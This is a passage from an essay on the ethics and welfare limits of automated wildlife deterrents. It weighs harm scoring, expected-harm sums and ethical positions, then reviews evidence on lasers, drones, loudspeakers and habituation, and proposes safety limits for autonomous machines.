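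These principles cover the aim, the evidence and the search for milder measures well, but they are weaker on weighing harm against damage. A manager could show significant damage, choose the least harmful method that works, and still cause harm greater than the damage. The fourth question therefore needs a separate answer.

### Scoring the harm to one animal

Comparing methods requires judging how bad each one is for the animal. Sharp and Saunders developed the Australian system for this, often called the humaneness matrix, in *A model for assessing the relative humaneness of pest animal control methods* (2011). New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries has applied it to that country's pest control tools.

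A panel of vets, welfare scientists and pest managers first writes down what the method involves, assuming that operators follow best practice. The panel then grades the animal's worst moment, from no impact to extreme, in five domains: food and water, exposure to heat or cold, injury and illness, restriction of behaviour, and mental state, which includes fear and pain. The mental grade usually becomes the overall grade, because problems in the other four domains harm the animal mainly through what it feels.

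The panel combines its grade for the impact with how long the impact lasts to get a number from 1 to 8. If the method kills, the panel also grades the animal's suffering between the act that kills it and its loss of consciousness, and combines that grade with how long the animal takes to lose consciousness to get a letter from A to H. The two grids follow the same pattern, so one table can show both.

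| Severity | Seconds | Minutes | Hours | Days | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / A | 1 / A | 1 / A | 1 / A | 1 / A |
| Mild | 2 / B | 3 / C | 4 / D | 5 / E | 6 / F |
| Moderate | 3 / C | 4 / D | 5 / E | 6 / F | 7 / G |
| Severe | 4 / D | 5 / E | 6 / F | 7 / G | 8 / H |
| Extreme | 5 / E | 6 / F | 7 / G | 8 / H | 8 / H |

A wild dog caught in a padded foothold trap suffers moderately for hours, which gives a score of 5. If a trapper then shoots it in the head, the full score is 5B. If it dies from strychnine on the trap, the full score is 5G. Poison baits such as 1080 all get a 1 for the period before the animal eats, so their scores differ only in the letter.

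Non-lethal methods do not always score better than lethal ones. *Assessing Animal Welfare Impacts in the Management of European Rabbits* (Baker, Sharp and Macdonald, 2016) gives scaring crows with a gas gun a 5, because the noise causes mild distress over days, and shooting them a 3A. A new rabbit fence also scores 5, because it cuts rabbits off from their feeding grounds, but an established one scores 1. De Ridder and Knight report a score of 5E to 6F for guard dogs, a supposedly non-lethal method, because the dogs sometimes chase and kill foxes.

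These scores mean that shooting crows is kinder than scaring them only if death itself does not count as a harm. The matrix measures how an animal dies but leaves out what it loses by dying, so an instant, painless death gets an A, the same score as no impact at all. The score for scaring crows may also be too harsh, because assessors apply the worst severity to the whole period even when the noise is intermittent.

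The scores only rank severity. Beausoleil, Baker and Sharp (2022), in *Scientific Assessment of the Welfare of Trapped Mammals*, warn against concluding from them that one trap is twice as bad as another. They also say that science cannot settle whether moderate pain for days is preferable to extreme breathlessness for hours. The grid's scores of 6 for the pain and 7 for the breathlessness therefore rest on a value judgement, and people who use the grid should know they are accepting it.

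The time bands are too wide for many machines. Baker and colleagues note that the model would give the same score to mole traps that take 3, 5 or 50 minutes to knock a mole out. A two-minute drone chase would likewise score the same as a fifty-minute one, though the longer chase could exhaust the animal. Baker and colleagues suggest finer bands for comparing similar methods, and anyone scoring a pursuit drone should use them.

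Assessors also base each score on what happens to most of the animals, so a machine could score well on the matrix while badly harming a large minority. They assume best practice, which is generous for a machine that works outdoors for months and can get mud on its lens. Beausoleil and colleagues recommend that panels publish their confidence in each score, on a scale from 0 (no animal data) to 3.

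### Adding up the expected harm

The matrix scores one animal at a time. Whether force is proportionate also depends on how many animals the machine affects, including the wrong ones, and on how likely each outcome is. A simple formula brings these together:

H = Σ (n × p × s × t)

H is the expected harm. Σ means adding up the results for every group of animals, target and non-target, and every outcome. For each group and outcome, n is the number of encounters, p is the chance that an encounter leads to that outcome, s is the intensity of suffering per hour, and t is how many hours the suffering lasts.

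Matrix scores cannot be used as values of s, because they only rank methods. Somebody has to choose the weights, and another reasonable person might choose different ones. The sum is therefore most useful for finding which assumption the answer depends on.

Suppose ten foxes and 40 other animals, such as badgers and hares, visit a lambing field during one season. The figures that follow are also illustrative. Mild distress counts as 1 point an hour, moderate as 3 and severe as 10.

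The farmer has three options. A new fence leaves each fox hungry and frustrated for two days in the first year, and every year one in twenty of the other animals gets tangled in it for two hours. A deterrent scares each fox 30 times, for 12 minutes each time, and goes off by mistake on 20 of the other animals' 200 passes. An automatic gun kills all ten foxes, one of them after two hours of suffering. It also hits one in a hundred of the other animals, which suffer for two hours before dying.

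| Measure | Harm to foxes (n × p × s × t) | Harm to other animals (n × p × s × t) | Total, year one | Total, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 10 × 1 × 1 × 48 = 480, first year only | 40 × 0.05 × 10 × 2 = 40 | 520 | 880 |
| Deterrent | 300 × 1 × 3 × 0.2 = 180 | 200 × 0.1 × 3 × 0.2 = 12 | 192 | 1,920 |
| Killing | 10 × 0.1 × 10 × 2 = 20 | 40 × 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 8 | 28 | 280 |

The ten-year totals assume that new foxes replace the dead ones every year.

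Killing causes by far the least suffering, but death itself has no weight in the table. If each death counts for more than about 16 points, equivalent to 16 hours of mild distress, killing is more harmful than the deterrent. Almost anyone who thinks death harms a fox at all would set the figure higher.

The deterrent does less total harm over the first three years, but the fence does less over four years or more, so the choice depends on how many years the farmer is planning for. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that a fence disturbs one generation of rabbits for a few days, while a farmer who shoots them has to do it again every year.

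To judge whether any of the measures is proportionate, we also need to count the harm to the lambs. Suppose the fence saves ten lambs a year, the deterrent saves six, and killing foxes saves four because new ones move in. Each attack causes half an hour of severe suffering, or 5 points. If we count only this suffering and not the deaths, the fence prevents 50 points of harm in the first year, the deterrent 30 and killing 20. On this count, all three measures are disproportionate because each causes more harm than it prevents.

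If every death, whether of a fox, a lamb or any other animal, now counts as 100 points, the fence prevents 1,050 points of harm and causes 520, so it passes. The deterrent also passes, preventing 630 points and causing 192. Killing fails because it prevents 420 points and causes 1,068. The value assigned to a death therefore determines both which measure does least harm and whether any of them is justified.

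A lamb saved from a fox usually goes to slaughter within months, so it arguably loses less by dying early. If its death therefore counts for less than 27 points, the deterrent is not justified.

Better evidence can also change the result of the weighing. If a single fox took those four lambs and the gun killed only that fox, the harm would fall to 150 points, less than the 420 prevented, so killing would pass the weighing. It would still fail the test as long as the fence works, because the fence is a milder measure.

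### Where the ethical positions disagree

Utilitarians add up harms in this way because they judge an act by its effects on everyone it touches. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that similar suffering counts equally whatever the species, so a fox's pain matters as much as a comparable pain in a lamb or a farmer. *Compassionate versus consequentialist conservation*, by Hampton et al., describes the general approach as permitting killing if it gives a better balance of good and bad effects on welfare than the alternatives.

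Singer has applied the same view to AI. *Including animals in ethics applied to AI* (Singer and Tse, 2023) reviewed 77 courses on AI or computer ethics and found none that discussed animals. Only seven of more than 200 papers and books discussed them, as did one of 72 statements of AI principles, from the Serbian government. Conscious machines, which are still hypothetical, came up far more often. For a utilitarian, this neglect wrongly leaves out animals' interests, most plainly when a machine is built to act on animals.

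The usual objection to weighing the harms is that nobody has the data. De Ridder and Knight did not attempt a utilitarian calculation for foxes, partly because nobody knows how many foxes people kill to protect livestock. They still conclude that lethal control "cannot be morally justified". This is stronger than their utilitarian argument supports, because they accept that killing would be right if it prevented more comparable suffering and death than it caused.

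De Ridder and Knight's better argument is that killing may not protect livestock. They contrast a 1981 survey of 859 British livestock farmers, 69% of whom believed that shooting foxes prevented losses, with a 2015 review by Stephen Harris, which found no convincing evidence that pest control significantly reduces fox numbers in Britain. The farmers and Harris could both be partly right, because shooting a fox that takes lambs stops that fox even if another moves in by the next spring.

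Tom Regan, who argued for animal rights, rejected weighing harms against benefits. He held that animals with beliefs, memories and a sense of the future have inherent value, and that nobody may harm them merely to produce a better overall outcome. A fox cannot understand that killing lambs is wrong, so it is as innocent as the lamb. Regan also thought people should leave wild animals alone.

De Ridder and Knight conclude that, on this view, lethal control and harmful non-lethal control are both wrong, except perhaps to stop an attack in progress. A brief shock or noise might be acceptable if the fox can get away from it. A workable rule for a machine would be to use only mild force, always leave the animal a way to escape, and use more force only during an attack.

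Utilitarians reply that under such a rule, some lambs would die that a little more force would have saved. A defender of rights can answer that the fox violates nobody's rights, and that a farmer who put lambs in a field with many foxes can also bring them indoors. Regan opposed farming animals for food in any case, so the disagreement extends to whether the lambs should be farmed at all.

Many conservationists care most about populations and species. If feral cats are wiping out a native marsupial, they see killing the cats as regrettable but right, and treat the cats' suffering as a reason to choose a less painful method. But it is hard to show that the killing works. *The Most Unwanted* cites research from the 1990s in which culling failed to control feral pigs, largely because their numbers rebounded. Justifying a cull on conservation grounds therefore requires evidence about the native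 species, not just a count of the cats killed.

Compassionate conservationists share the concern for wild species but do not accept killing individual animals to protect them. Animal People Forum's *Rather Than Kill Animals “Softly,” Don’t Kill Them At All*, a reply to the consensus principles, welcomes them as guidance but maintains that killing for conservation is inhumane however gently people do it. The disagreement depends on whether harm that people allow counts as much as harm they cause. If it does, sparing a cat means accepting the deaths of the animals it goes on to eat. Otherwise, a machine that kills is much worse than one that fails to prevent a killing.

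Farmers have an economic interest in controlling animals. De Ridder and Knight quote estimates that foxes kill about 700,000 lambs a year in Australia, and that British keepers of free-range poultry lose 2% of their birds to foxes. British landowners may also have a legal duty to control some species, including rabbits. De Ridder and Knight leave out economic losses because animals do not understand them, but people writing rules for farm machines have to consider them, because farmers often buy the machines solely to prevent lost income.

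Whether protecting a farmer's income justifies force still depends on the alternatives. Where a fence would work, the farmer can claim at most the extra cost of the fence over the gun. The question is then whether it is fair to ask the farmer to pay that difference, or whether the public should pay part of it.

Before killing is considered, most of these positions support requiring evidence of real damage and preferring whatever harms animals least. Only Regan's would leave the animals alone from the start. A rule-maker can write these requirements into a machine's rules without deciding which position is right, but permitting the machine to kill requires choosing between them.

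### "Pest", "feral" and "protected"

What people may do to an animal depends largely on how it is labelled. *The Most Unwanted* describes *Brighton v Will*, an Australian case in which a man stabbed a dog with a pitchfork, hung it from a tree and killed it with a mallet. The court found the killing abjectly cruel but held that it was not a crime under the provision in question, because the man had exterminated a pest. The case later went back to the local court for a new decision.

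How people classify an animal can also change without any change in the animal. In 1883, New South Wales declared cats the enemy of the rabbit, and people released tens of thousands of them across Australia. People now target those cats' descendants. The EU lowered the wolf's protection in 2025, which did not change how much a rubber bullet hurts a wolf.

Labels such as "protected" and "pest" can be good reasons to change the decision about whether a machine may act. Protected animals are often rare, and the death of a rare animal does more damage to its population. The label "pest" may reflect real evidence of damage, but that evidence needs checking for the animals and place in question. No label changes how intensely or how long an animal suffers. Limits on pain, fear and exhaustion should therefore depend on what the species can feel, and the label should affect only whether the machine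 may act and for what purpose.

Some labels also depend on facts a camera can't see. A feral cat and a lost pet can look identical, because the difference lies in how they live and whether anyone owns them. A machine permitted to act on "feral cats" therefore detects cats and relies on an assumption about who lives nearby to treat them as feral.

### Fish, crustaceans and insects

Any value assigned to an animal's suffering assumes that the animal can suffer, which is less certain for some animals than for mammals and birds. The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers all vertebrates, including fish, as well as crabs, lobsters, octopuses and their relatives, but not insects. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, a 2024 statement by scientists and philosophers, says there is a realistic possibility that insects are conscious.

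One response is to give the animal the benefit of the doubt. Sharp and Saunders say that assessors who don't know whether an animal will suffer severely should assume that it will. Regan took the same approach to whether an animal has rights. Doing this for every insect would make most pest control, and much ordinary farming, very hard to justify.

Another response is to multiply the expected harm by the probability that the animal is sentient. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a mosquito has a 1% chance of being sentient and that, if it is, it suffers a hundredth as intensely as a bird. Killing 10,000 mosquitoes would then count as much as making one bird suffer for as long as each mosquito does, and killing a million would count as much as doing so to 100 birds. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, and a tenfold change in either changes the result tenfold.

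The probability that mosquitoes are sentient often cancels out when people compare ways of killing them. A mosquito-hunting drone and an insecticide both kill mosquitoes, so the choice between them depends on how many insects each kills, how quickly, and what else it harms. The probability matters when people weigh insects against something else, such as a person's risk of malaria, but the case for killing mosquitoes to prevent malaria is strong at almost any plausible probability.

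Some Norwegian salmon farms use underwater lasers that find sea lice by camera and burn them off the fish. Sea lice are small crustaceans that the British Act does not cover. They injure salmon, which very probably feel pain. These considerations favour using the laser, provided it rarely hits the salmon.

The evidence that fish, crabs and lobsters can feel pain is good enough to apply the full test to them. For insects, a sensible minimum is to take the easy precautions of killing quickly, killing no more than the aim requires, and not harming other species. A mosquito-killing drone that also kills moths and bees fails that standard, whether or not any of these insects can feel pain.

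## Choosing and limiting deterrents: sound, light and pursuit

Any harm a deterrent does is pointless if the animal doesn't move, so anyone setting limits on a laser, drone or loudspeaker first needs to know whether it works on the species in question. Researchers have studied effectiveness far more than harm. They have counted the ducks that land in a field and measured how far bears run, but have rarely examined the animals afterwards.

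### Lasers

A bird-scaring laser sweeps a green spot across the ground. Birds react to the spot as if it were a physical threat and usually fly off before it reaches them. The device is silent and can cover fields hundreds of metres wide. It works best between sunset and dawn, when the spot stands out.

The most impressive result comes from a Dutch free-range egg farm with about 38,000 hens, where wild ducks can bring in avian influenza. For *Efficacy of an automated laser for reducing wild bird visits*, Elbers and Gonzales (2021) filmed the 1.5 hectares next to the barn for 29 days in December without a laser, then for 28 days in January with one. The laser swept the area from late afternoon until ten in the morning, while the hens were indoors. Mallards came on 28 of the 29 days without the laser and on one of the 28 days with it. Visits by all wild birds fell by 98.2%.

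The trial had no second farm without a laser, so a change in the weather or the migration could explain some of the drop. It is unlikely to explain much, because the same researchers had filmed the farm in an earlier winter, and the reduction is about 99% compared with either December or January of that winter. The result may still not hold for other species or seasons.

This laser had no detector, so it swept the ground whether or not a duck was there. Visits by songbirds such as blackbirds and wagtails fell by 96%, while stone martens, rats and mice ignored the beam. A farmer worried about bird flu may welcome the drop in songbirds, but in a vineyard where only starlings eat the grapes, the laser would disturb many other birds for no reason.

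Other trials found smaller effects, though they measured different things. Aberystwyth University describes an American trial in which a randomly moving laser reduced the number of damaged sweetcorn ears by 33% over three years, compared with an unprotected plot. On a duck farm in Taiwan, a camera-guided laser repelled 40.3% of wild birds a day. The system rarely misidentified the farm's own ducks as wild birds, but the wild birds got used to the laser and it worked poorly in bright light. The sweetcorn figure is probably the most useful of the three for a crop farmer because it measures crop damage, which may matter more to the farmer than how many birds visit.

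Machines should not use lasers to deter deer. APHIS's *The Use of Lasers in Wildlife Damage Management* (2025), a risk assessment by the animal health agency of the US Department of Agriculture, cites studies in which red, green and blue lasers all failed to disperse deer at night.

### Whether lasers damage birds' eyes

APHIS concludes that its own use of lasers poses a negligible risk to wildlife. Its staff used them on about 1,900 jobs a year from 2016 to 2020, dispersing nearly 700,000 animals a year, and recorded no injuries. But nobody examines the eyes of birds after they fly away, and a bird with a burned retina might show no sign of it. APHIS notes that in people, visible laser light can injure the retina without causing pain.

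Elbers and Gonzales argue that lasers are probably harmless because birds came back to the farm within days of the laser being switched off. This shows that the birds were not frightened for long, but not that they could see properly or even that they were the same birds.

Laboratory results are more worrying. For a Purdue University thesis, *Effects of Laser Power and Exposure Time on the Avian Eye*, Harris (2021) exposed house sparrows and starlings to lasers and found swollen corneas, cataracts and retinal atrophy. In starlings, longer exposure made corneal swelling and retinal damage more likely. According to APHIS, the laser was one metre from the birds and the exposures lasted up to a second. APHIS also cites a Purdue experiment in which weaker lasers at the same distance changed how sparrows searched for food and how much they ate.

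The main opposing evidence comes from a 2000 experiment. Researchers aimed a laser at the eyes of five captive cormorants from 1, 13 and 33 metres and found no damage one or two days later.

The two findings are compatible, because the lasers differed greatly in power. Regulators classify lasers by their danger to human eyes. Class 3B runs from 5 to just under 500 milliwatts, and Class 4 covers anything stronger. The cormorant laser produced 5 milliwatts, while Harris found the damage with a Class 4 laser. The Dutch farm's laser was Class 3B but could be set as high as 499 milliwatts, about a hundred times the power of the one that did not harm the cormorants. APHIS sensibly forbids its staff to use Class 4 lasers, but a laser just below the 500-milliwatt limit is hardly safer than one just above it.

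### An exposure limit a machine could enforce

Laser safety standards for people set a maximum permissible exposure, which depends mainly on the wavelength and how long the light enters the eye. Engineers use this limit to calculate the distance beyond which the beam is safe to look at. Birds have no equivalent standard. Until one exists, a rule can limit the factors that determine the dose a bird receives.

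For a beam that sweeps straight across an eye, the dose is roughly

H = 4P / (π × w × v)

where H is the energy per square metre, P is the laser's power in watts, w is the width of the beam at the bird in metres, and v is the beam's speed across the eye in metres per second. The formula follows from two simpler steps. The beam spreads its power over a circle of area πw²/4, and takes w/v seconds to pass. Multiplying power per area by time gives H.

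A half-watt beam 5 centimetres wide that crosses a bird at 5 metres a second delivers about 2.5 joules per square metre. If the beam slows to half a metre a second, the dose is ten times as high. If the motor jams while the beam is on the bird's eye, the eye receives a hundred times the original dose in one second.

Distance matters for a similar reason. A rotating laser beam that moves at 5 metres a second at a distance of 50 metres moves at only 1 metre a second at 10 metres. The beam is also narrower at 10 metres, so a bird there gets more than five times the dose it would get at 50 metres.

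Morgan Chaney and colleagues at Purdue have tried to measure real exposure by fixing two cameras to a drone, facing sideways like a bird's eyes, and flying it between lasers. The Wildlife Society's *Can bird-repellent lasers be more eye friendly?* reports that their preliminary model predicted possible eye damage at close range and low beam speeds, with the probability falling beyond 30 metres. This is thin evidence for a safety standard, but it is enough for a provisional one:

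- Use the lowest power that moves the birds, and do not raise it to compensate for daylight.
- Set a minimum beam speed, and cut the beam whenever the motor stalls or slows down to turn.
- Keep the beam off any ground within 30 metres of the laser.
- End every sweep on the ground inside the site, away from water, windows and other reflective surfaces.
- Never aim at a bird that the camera has detected. Start the sweep to one side of it.

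The 30-metre rule would have left only about a twentieth of the protected area uncovered by the Dutch laser, which stood in a corner. The last rule is more controversial, because many camera-guided lasers are designed to aim at the bird, and Aberystwyth University counts this as an advantage. APHIS trains its staff to aim at vegetation or other surfaces near the birds and never at their eyes. APHIS's practice seems the better one to build into a machine, because a bird that sees the spot coming has a reason to leave before the light reaches it.

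### Drones against bears and wolves

A drone is more effective than a laser because it can follow an animal, whereas a laser works only while the animal is looking at the right patch of ground. Following the animal also creates most of the drone's risks.

The best comparison of drones with older methods comes from Montana, where a state wildlife biologist spent six years driving grizzly bears away from farms and towns. *Drones outperform dogs for hazing bears* (2025) reports 163 attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the bear moved more than 200 metres away.

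| Method | Attempts | Success | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 35 | 91% | Cannot fly in rain or high wind |
| Truck | 52 | 85% | Canals, fences and crops get in the way |
| Projectiles, such as cracker shells and paintballs | 46 | 74% | Firearms unsafe in towns or when fire risk is high |
| Dogs | 30 | 57% | Often failed to notice distant bears, and chased porcupines |

The title is accurate about dogs, though the study used only two, both Airedales afraid of gunfire. The results do not establish that drones work better than trucks, because the difference between 91% and 85% was not statistically significant and the biologist could not assign the methods at random (for example, only one member of the team had a drone). The drone's clearest advantage was that it could keep up with a bear across ground that stopped a truck.

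Smithsonian magazine reports that wolves killed 11 cows in 20 days in Oregon's Klamath Basin before government staff began patrolling at night with drones. During the 85-day test, wolves killed two cattle, according to The Wildlife Society. At the earlier rate, they would have killed about 47.

The drone did not scare every wolf at first. One dropped into a play bow, apparently taking it for a toy. The team added a loudspeaker and shouted at the wolves through it, which worked much better. The drone also interrupted an attack on a steer, which survived.

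The drop from 47 expected deaths to two is large, but the trial had no control group, such as a similar herd left without drones over the same nights. The staff started after three unusually bad weeks, so losses would probably have eased anyway. The pack might also have moved on. The Fence Post's *Hazing wolves from cattle with a drone* adds that each evening the crew pushed the cattle several hundred yards away from the forest, then watched for wolves with thermal cameras. Moving the cattle could by itself have prevented some attacks. The rescued steer is good evidence that a drone can stop an attack, but nobody can say how many of the other 45 cattle the drones saved.

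A better trial would choose at random which nights the drone flies and keep everything else the same. Wolves may stay away for several nights after a scare, so the researchers would have to alternate whole weeks with and without the drone, or compare different herds.

### What the pilots were doing

People piloted the drones in both studies. In Montana they chose the safest direction to drive each bear, away from houses, roads and livestock, and steered it back when it dodged. They also asked landowners for permission and warned the neighbours. In Oregon, pilots now begin with three randomly chosen recordings, such as rock music or a film argument (Attanasio, 2025, *Cattle ranchers talk to wolves by blasting AC/DC’s ‘Thunderstruck’*). If these fail, the pilot can shout or pick another clip.

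So we can't tell from either study how well an autonomous drone would do. The deer drone GUARD is closer to being autonomous, but it trained mainly on virtual deer, which flee however the programmer decided. Dustin Ranglack, who leads the Oregon research, expects better AI to help drones recognise wolves and fly without a pilot. Even then, a designer would have to choose settings for where to drive the animal and when to give up, which the pilots decided themselves.

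Relying on a drone can also make things worse if it runs out of power. Undark's *To Protect Livestock From Predators, Some Look to the Skies* describes a night in Oregon when a drone found a wolf but had to fly home before scaring it off. A ground crew stopped the attack, but the cow was so badly injured that it had to be put down. An unattended drone needs enough charge in reserve to finish driving an animal away, and should call a person if it cannot.

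### How long a chase may last

Running uses an animal's energy and can overheat it on a hot day. Colorado's wolf rules forbid a chase long enough to injure the wolf but give no figure. Figures from the Montana study suggest a limit of about two minutes for bears. In that study, a bear was counted as running if it moved faster than 2 metres a second, and at that speed it would cover the 200 metres needed for success in 100 seconds. The chase has worked once the bear has gone that far, and it probably isn't working if the bear is still close after two minutes.

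Two minutes is therefore a reasonable starting limit for a similar animal on open ground, with a long rest before the next attempt, though it has not been proven safe. The Montana study used ten minutes in deciding whether a pursuit was possible, but that figure describes what the terrain allowed and is unsuitable as a welfare standard. The bears fled more than a kilometre on average, so even a short chase can cause a long run.

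The drone must also leave the animal a safe escape route. Even a mild scare can lead to injury if the animal flees into a fence, river or road, and APHIS warns that birds flushed in the dark can fly into buildings. A machine can store a map of such hazards and be programmed not to start when the only way out leads towards one. This limit is one of the easier ones to program because it does not require judging the animal's emotions.

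Chasing an animal with a drone also disturbs other animals. Daniel Anderson, a Montana rancher quoted in Undark, found that deer, moose and cranes acted startled when his drone was still hundreds of yards away, so he now flies it less. A drone on constant patrol could disturb animals across a whole valley to scare one wolf, so it makes more sense to keep it on the ground until another sensor detects something.

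### Young animals and nests

The Montana team recorded 74% of its attempts in May and June, when many young bears have just left their mothers. A mother with cubs may live near people because large males, which sometimes kill cubs, avoid people. Chasing the family off could push the cubs towards those males. The study's author accepts this risk because a bear that keeps causing trouble may be killed, which would orphan the cubs.

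That argument is plausible, but the study does not show how often chases separated families. When a mother had young with her, the team recorded data only for her, to avoid counting one family as several independent results. This was statistically sound, but a cub that fell behind would not have affected the success rate.

A machine should stop an autonomous chase and call a person whenever its camera detects a small animal with a larger one. Banning chases during the season when animals have dependent young would be simpler, but in Montana it would rule out most of the occasions when people wanted help. For species whose young the camera cannot recognise, a seasonal ban is the only safeguard.

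Birds on nests need a different rule. A parent that keeps leaving its eggs may let them chill, even if each scare lasts only a minute. The Dutch laser trial took place in December and January, so its results don't cover nesting birds. For most wild birds, a machine can switch off during the nesting season unless someone has checked the site for nests. Feral pigeons can breed all year, so a seasonal shutdown would not be enough to protect their nests. If a bird keeps returning to the same spot within minutes, it probably has a strong reason to be there, and the machine could stop and alert someone to look for a nest.

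### Sound, and machines on the ground

Loudspeakers frighten animals with sudden noise or with sounds that signal danger, such as a predator's call or a bird's distress cry. Several ground machines combine both kinds of sound with lights or movement.

Japan's "Monster Wolf", made by Ohta Seiki, is a furry mechanical wolf with glowing red eyes. When its sensor detects an animal, the head turns, the eyes flash and a speaker plays howls, gunshots or human voices. Farmers use it against deer and boar, and some towns have installed it against bears. The evidence that it works comes mostly from the maker and its customers. Some of it may well be right, but an animal that stays away from a field after encountering the machine once or twice may have moved to the next field or finished eating.

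Aberystwyth University's robot, Bwgan, drives around a field of crops, choosing at random among several routes and many sounds. It should eventually return to a solar charging station at night. It is still in early testing, so its makers have no results on crop damage yet.

Researchers in Italy are testing a four-legged robot against wolves. The trials began on the Cansiglio plateau in the autumn of 2026, according to Zazoom's *Cani robot contro i lupi* (2026). The regional government and the University of Padua are backing the 70,000-euro project, which also uses ultrasound and flashing lights. Zazoom's *Cani-robot per fermare gli assalti dei lupi ai greggi* (2026) reports that the project has caused a public row. Supporters say traditional deterrents are no longer enough. A representative of ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute, said the robot's effectiveness still had to be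 verified, according to Zazoom's *Lupi in Italia Genovesi Ispra* (2026). Qué!'s *Perros robot contra lobos* (2026) reports that the prototype has not yet saved a flock.

The robot probably belongs to a wider programme. Regione del Veneto's *Accordo di collaborazione scientifica* (2024) is an agreement with a Padua research centre to develop mobile wolf deterrents, with controlled and field trials and a final report due by April 2027. It acknowledges that traditional protection is often the most cost-effective choice where wolves are established, especially for sheep and goats. Such protection is harder to use for cattle that graze unattended. A robot that frightens wolves is therefore easier to justify on a remote cattle pasture than beside a flock that a farmer could fence in at night.

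Zazoom's *Ecco Remo il cane robot per difendersi dai lupi* (2026) describes Remo, a robot dog meant to protect against wolves, as posing no risk to animals. Remo doesn't bite, but its ultrasound might still harm them.

### Protecting animals' hearing

Loud noise can permanently damage a mammal's hearing by killing sensory cells in the inner ear. Birds can regrow these cells, but a bird that hears badly for some weeks may fail to notice a hawk. Tracking where an animal flees would not reveal either injury.

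In open air, sound from a small source weakens with distance roughly as

L(r) = L(1) − 20 × log₁₀(r)

where L(1) is the level in decibels one metre from the speaker and L(r) is the level r metres away. A speaker that produces 120 decibels at one metre gives about 100 at ten metres and 80 at a hundred. If an operator sets the volume to startle a wolf at the far end of a pasture, a fox sniffing the speaker when it goes off gets a dangerous blast.

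The sound limit should therefore apply at the closest point an animal can reach, rather than at the distance where the operator hopes to scare it. A machine that can measure distance can turn the volume down when an animal is near. One that cannot should have a barrier around the speaker, or start each burst quietly so that a nearby animal can get away before the sound gets loud. A gradual start may startle animals less and so be less effective, but that seems acceptable if it avoids deafening them.

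Ultrasound needs particular care. People cannot hear it, so a farmer will not notice if a fault leaves it running all night. Wolves, dogs and sheep hear well above the human range. Air absorbs ultrasound quickly, so the source has to be louder to reach the same distance as audible sound. A robot that emits ultrasound towards the woods from beside a flock may expose the sheep to far more of it than any wolf, so someone needs to measure the level where the sheep stand.

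### Habituation

Aberystwyth University says birds usually take days to get used to a scarer, and sometimes only hours. The captive bears described earlier took about three weeks.

A simple model shows why frequency matters. Suppose each harmless scare reduces the animal's response by 5%. After n scares, what remains is

R(n) = R(0) × 0.95ⁿ

so the response halves after about 14 scares. A device that goes off ten times a night reaches that point on the second night, while one that goes off once a week takes about three months. Real animals also recover some of their fear between scares, which favours the quieter device even more. The 5% is only an illustration, but the lesson is robust: every false alarm teaches an animal that the machine is harmless. Better detection spares animals needless fear and also keeps the deterrent working for longer.

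Most trials are too short to rule out habituation. Elbers and Gonzales saw none in 28 days, which they say is longer than earlier trials ran. Aberystwyth University reports none in 35 days with RobotFalcon, a piloted drone built to look like a peregrine, but doubts that this would last. Nobody knows yet whether the wolves in Oregon will habituate to drones. Mary Rickert, a California rancher whose land the drones patrolled, told Attanasio she feared the wolves would eventually realise, "this isn't going to hurt me."

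Varying the stimulus helps, and an operator can do this by changing the sound, moving the speaker or randomising the laser's path. But birds can still get used to an unpredictable deterrent if it only annoys them, as wild birds did with the Taiwanese laser, which selected its targets by camera and fired only when they appeared.

An autonomous machine should not be able to turn up a deterrent by itself when animals start to ignore it. If the louder noise also has no consequence, the animals will get used to that too, even at full volume. A fading response is a reason to stop and try something different, or to build a fence.

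### Mild first or painful first

The usual way to deter a persistent animal is an escalation sequence, a fixed order of stimuli from mild to strong with conditions for moving to the next. The Oregon pilots follow a loose version of one. But the Montana study notes that some bear managers recommend starting with the most painful stimulus so that the bear quickly learns to fear people.

Starting with the harsher deterrent can harm an animal less overall if it prevents return visits. Suppose a noise does a bear 1 point of harm and works three times out of four, while a rubber bullet does 10 points and always works. Trying the noise first and firing only if it fails does an average of 3.5 points of harm per visit. If the bear comes back twice more, the average total is 10.5 points, slightly more than the harm from one rubber bullet that kept it away for good.

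The bear managers could be right about a bear that keeps returning, but only if pain teaches a lasting lesson, and the evidence for that is mixed. The Montana study found signs that bears learned to avoid people, including fewer incidents as each year went on, but could not rule out other causes. Studies in crowded places such as Lake Tahoe found that projectiles drove bears away but did not change their behaviour in the long run, perhaps because bears there meet so many people who do them no harm.

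The case for starting with mild deterrents is even stronger for an autonomous machine, because the machine will sometimes target the wrong animal, and a needless flash of light does much less damage than a needless rubber bullet. Badly aimed projectiles have also killed bears. A person who knows a particular bear's history can decide whether it needs a harsher deterrent.

### A system that learns which sounds work

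Some engineers have tried to slow habituation by using machines that learn. Aberystwyth University describes a system called Anti-adaptive Harmful Birds Repelling, which, like GUARD, uses reinforcement learning. It chooses from a bank of sounds, including explosions and predator calls, according to how the birds react. Over many trials it learns sequences that birds find hard to get used to.

In small trials, one pattern of sound kept captive birds from pecking fruit for up to 46% longer than other patterns. This is encouraging, but 46% was the best result, and the caged birds could not leave. The trials measured how long sound could delay a bird from eating, while a farmer wants to know whether a free bird will go elsewhere and stay there. Free birds may be easier to move because they have other food, or harder because they can learn to feed between sounds.

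A system like this will also select whichever sounds get the biggest reaction, so it needs the same kind of hard limits as GUARD. The designer can cap the number of sounds per hour and, before training starts, remove any sound that exceeds the volume limit.

### Where the animals go

Animals driven off one site may settle on another nearby. Elbers and Gonzales report that birds driven off by lasers, in their own trial and in earlier ones, settled in nearby pastures just beyond the beam's reach. When the laser stopped, songbirds returned after two days and ducks after six. The laser may have moved the farmer's problem to a neighbour's land. If that neighbour also keeps poultry, the ducks may pose a flu risk there.

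The Montana bears did better, partly because the pilots chose where to send them. On average they ended up about 950 metres from the nearest road, compared with 560 before, and about 300 metres farther from buildings. An autonomous machine can do the same if someone marks acceptable destinations on its map and gets the landowners' agreement. Anyone testing it should also measure damage on the surrounding land, since animals that stop visiting one field may have moved to the next.

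The problem grows with the number of machines. Geese chased from one pasture lose some feeding time and land in another. If every pasture along a migration route has a laser, they may spend much of the winter flying and find too little to eat, even if each machine stays within its limits. Elbers and Gonzales say that researchers should study the ecological effects before the poultry industry adopts lasers on a large scale. Until then, a regulator could require farms that use lasers to leave some fields undisturbed, and could pay farmers for the grass the geese eat.

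## Moving livestock with warning sounds and electric pulses

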